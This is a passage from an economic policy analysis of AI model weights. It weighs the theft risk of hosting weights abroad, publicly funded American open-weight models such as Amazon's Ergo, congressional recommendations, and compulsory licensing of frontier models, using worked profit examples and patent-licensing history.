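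Placing weights abroad is riskier, because a single theft can cost the developer far more than a foreign site earns. Suppose a new site raises the developer's profit by 5%, or $96 million over the model's life, and that a thief who stole the weights at release would sell the model immediately. The theft would cost the developer about $880 million, so the site is worth having only if the chance of such a theft is below 11%. If competition from identical copies also halved the share of profit that the developer keeps, the limit would fall to about 7%. The risk grows with each site. Ten sites, each with an independent 2% chance of theft, have an 18% chance of at least one. The developer's calculation also leaves out what other American developers would lose to the stolen model.

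The case for exports also depends on developers having spare computing capacity. When chips are short, serving a foreign customer uses capacity that could have served an American one or run an experiment. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it could serve more foreign customers by doing less research. Foreign sales would then still bring in money for training but leave less compute for it, at least until the developer could buy more.

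### American open-weight models

Giving weights away reaches the most foreign users but earns the least from them, so someone else usually has to pay for the training. Congress is considering whether taxpayers should pay. In July 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security asked whether the lack of an American open-weight strategy was forcing companies to choose between "expensive or restricted U.S. models" and cheap Chinese ones (*Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026). By September Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

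The joint report of 20 November went further. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance customers wanted. Smalley reports that their 12 recommendations include:

- an initiative to build American open-weight models
- a standard for where models come from, and a list of the AI components in each product
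- a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure
- systematic testing of Chinese models

The committees cite the cheap Chinese telecoms equipment that American carriers bought for its price as a warning. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

A subsidised open model competes with closed American models as well as with Chinese ones. Whether it shortens the closed models' lead depends on how good it is. Amazon's Ergo is six months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's estimate, so it changes little for customers willing to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is three months behind. A subsidised American model only two months behind would cut the lead from three months to two, and that month is worth $140 million per training run in the base example.

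Until an American open model is good enough for customers who refuse to use Chinese models, closed developers can keep charging those customers a premium. The committees' proposed ban would help Anthropic and OpenAI by enlarging this group, but the committees' open-weight initiative would give the same customers a cheap alternative.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December without the backing of a federal initiative. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reported that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

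Many customers can work around a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose an attempt costs $1 with Opus and 10 cents with Ergo. Sending 100 tasks to Opus costs $100. A customer could try Ergo first, for $10, and send its 35 failures to Opus for $35. The bill falls to $45, and Anthropic's income from the work falls by 65%. This works only if software can detect the failures. If people have to find and repair them, using Ergo alone saves $90 per 100 tasks but causes 20 more failures, so Opus is the better buy once a failure costs more than $4.50 to find and repair.

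Like Alibaba, Amazon can afford to give a model away because it rents out the computers that people need to run it. Models and computers are complements, meaning that when one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. Publishing at release costs the base developer $840 million compared with a six-month lead. At a profit margin of 20%, a cloud company would make that up with $4.2 billion of additional rentals over 18 months, or $2.8 billion a year. Nvidia could do the same through chip sales. A company that sells only models would have to take the whole loss.

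The calculation is easier still for Amazon, because a model six months behind the frontier has little lead to give up. Amazon can also earn something through its stake in Anthropic when customers choose Claude. But it gains nothing when people run Ergo on a competitor's cloud, and rentals that replace other business on its own cloud aren't additional income. This kind of funding also depends on the sponsor's interests. A cloud company needs open models good enough to attract customers to its data centres, but it has less reason to pay for one that would beat the frontier.

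### Licensing by order

A government could also require closed developers to share. Sequoia proposes a mild version in which American developers would sell vetted companies in the United States and allied countries the right to train on their models' answers, with metering and audits. The rights might cover only some abilities, exclude the most dangerous ones and apply to models somewhat behind the frontier. Sequoia hopes for a voluntary market, but suggests the government could otherwise make such access a condition of major federal AI contracts.

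Sequoia has an interest in making these rights available because it invests in companies that would buy them, but its complaint is still fair. The terms for GPT and Claude forbid this kind of training, so American open-model developers have had to learn from Chinese models that may themselves have learned from American ones.

Compulsory licensing to every buyer would be much harsher. Before any fees, licensing the weights at release would cost the developer as much as publishing them. If identical copies halved the share of profit it keeps, the base example's gain of $420 million would become a loss of $960 million. Licensees would together have to pay about $77 million a month for 18 months to make up the difference. A much lower fee would in effect force the developer to publish the weights, and a much higher one would attract no buyers. To set the fee well, a regulator would need to know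 what the developer would have earned with its lead, which even the developer can only guess.

The results of forcing companies to license patents are more encouraging than this arithmetic, although they are evidence about AI only by analogy. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned patents and later licensed them to American companies. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) found that American invention in the affected areas of chemistry rose by 20%. *Compulsory Licensing and Innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) found that invention in Germany was also higher, by 28%, in fields where licensing had taken place.

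In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the American telephone monopoly Bell license all its existing patents, nearly all free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Within the industry, Bell still controlled the market, and the patents did not help newcomers much. An AI start-up with a licence for Claude but no chips to run it on might be in a similar position.

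The analogy is weakest on the point that matters most for training budgets, because the German and Bell orders applied to existing inventions, whose owners could not respond by declining to make them. Developers could anticipate a standing rule for AI models and decline to train new ones. Patents are also public, and a company that licenses one still has to learn how to make the product, while a company that receives weights has a finished product the same day. "Every buyer" would include Moonshot and DeepSeek unless the law excluded them, and if it did, they could look for the licensee with the worst security.

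Delaying licensing would remove much of the harm to the developer. Licensing that began six months after release, when a cheap substitute would have arrived anyway, would cost the base developer $360 million instead of $1.38 billion. The training run would still make $60 million before any licence fees.
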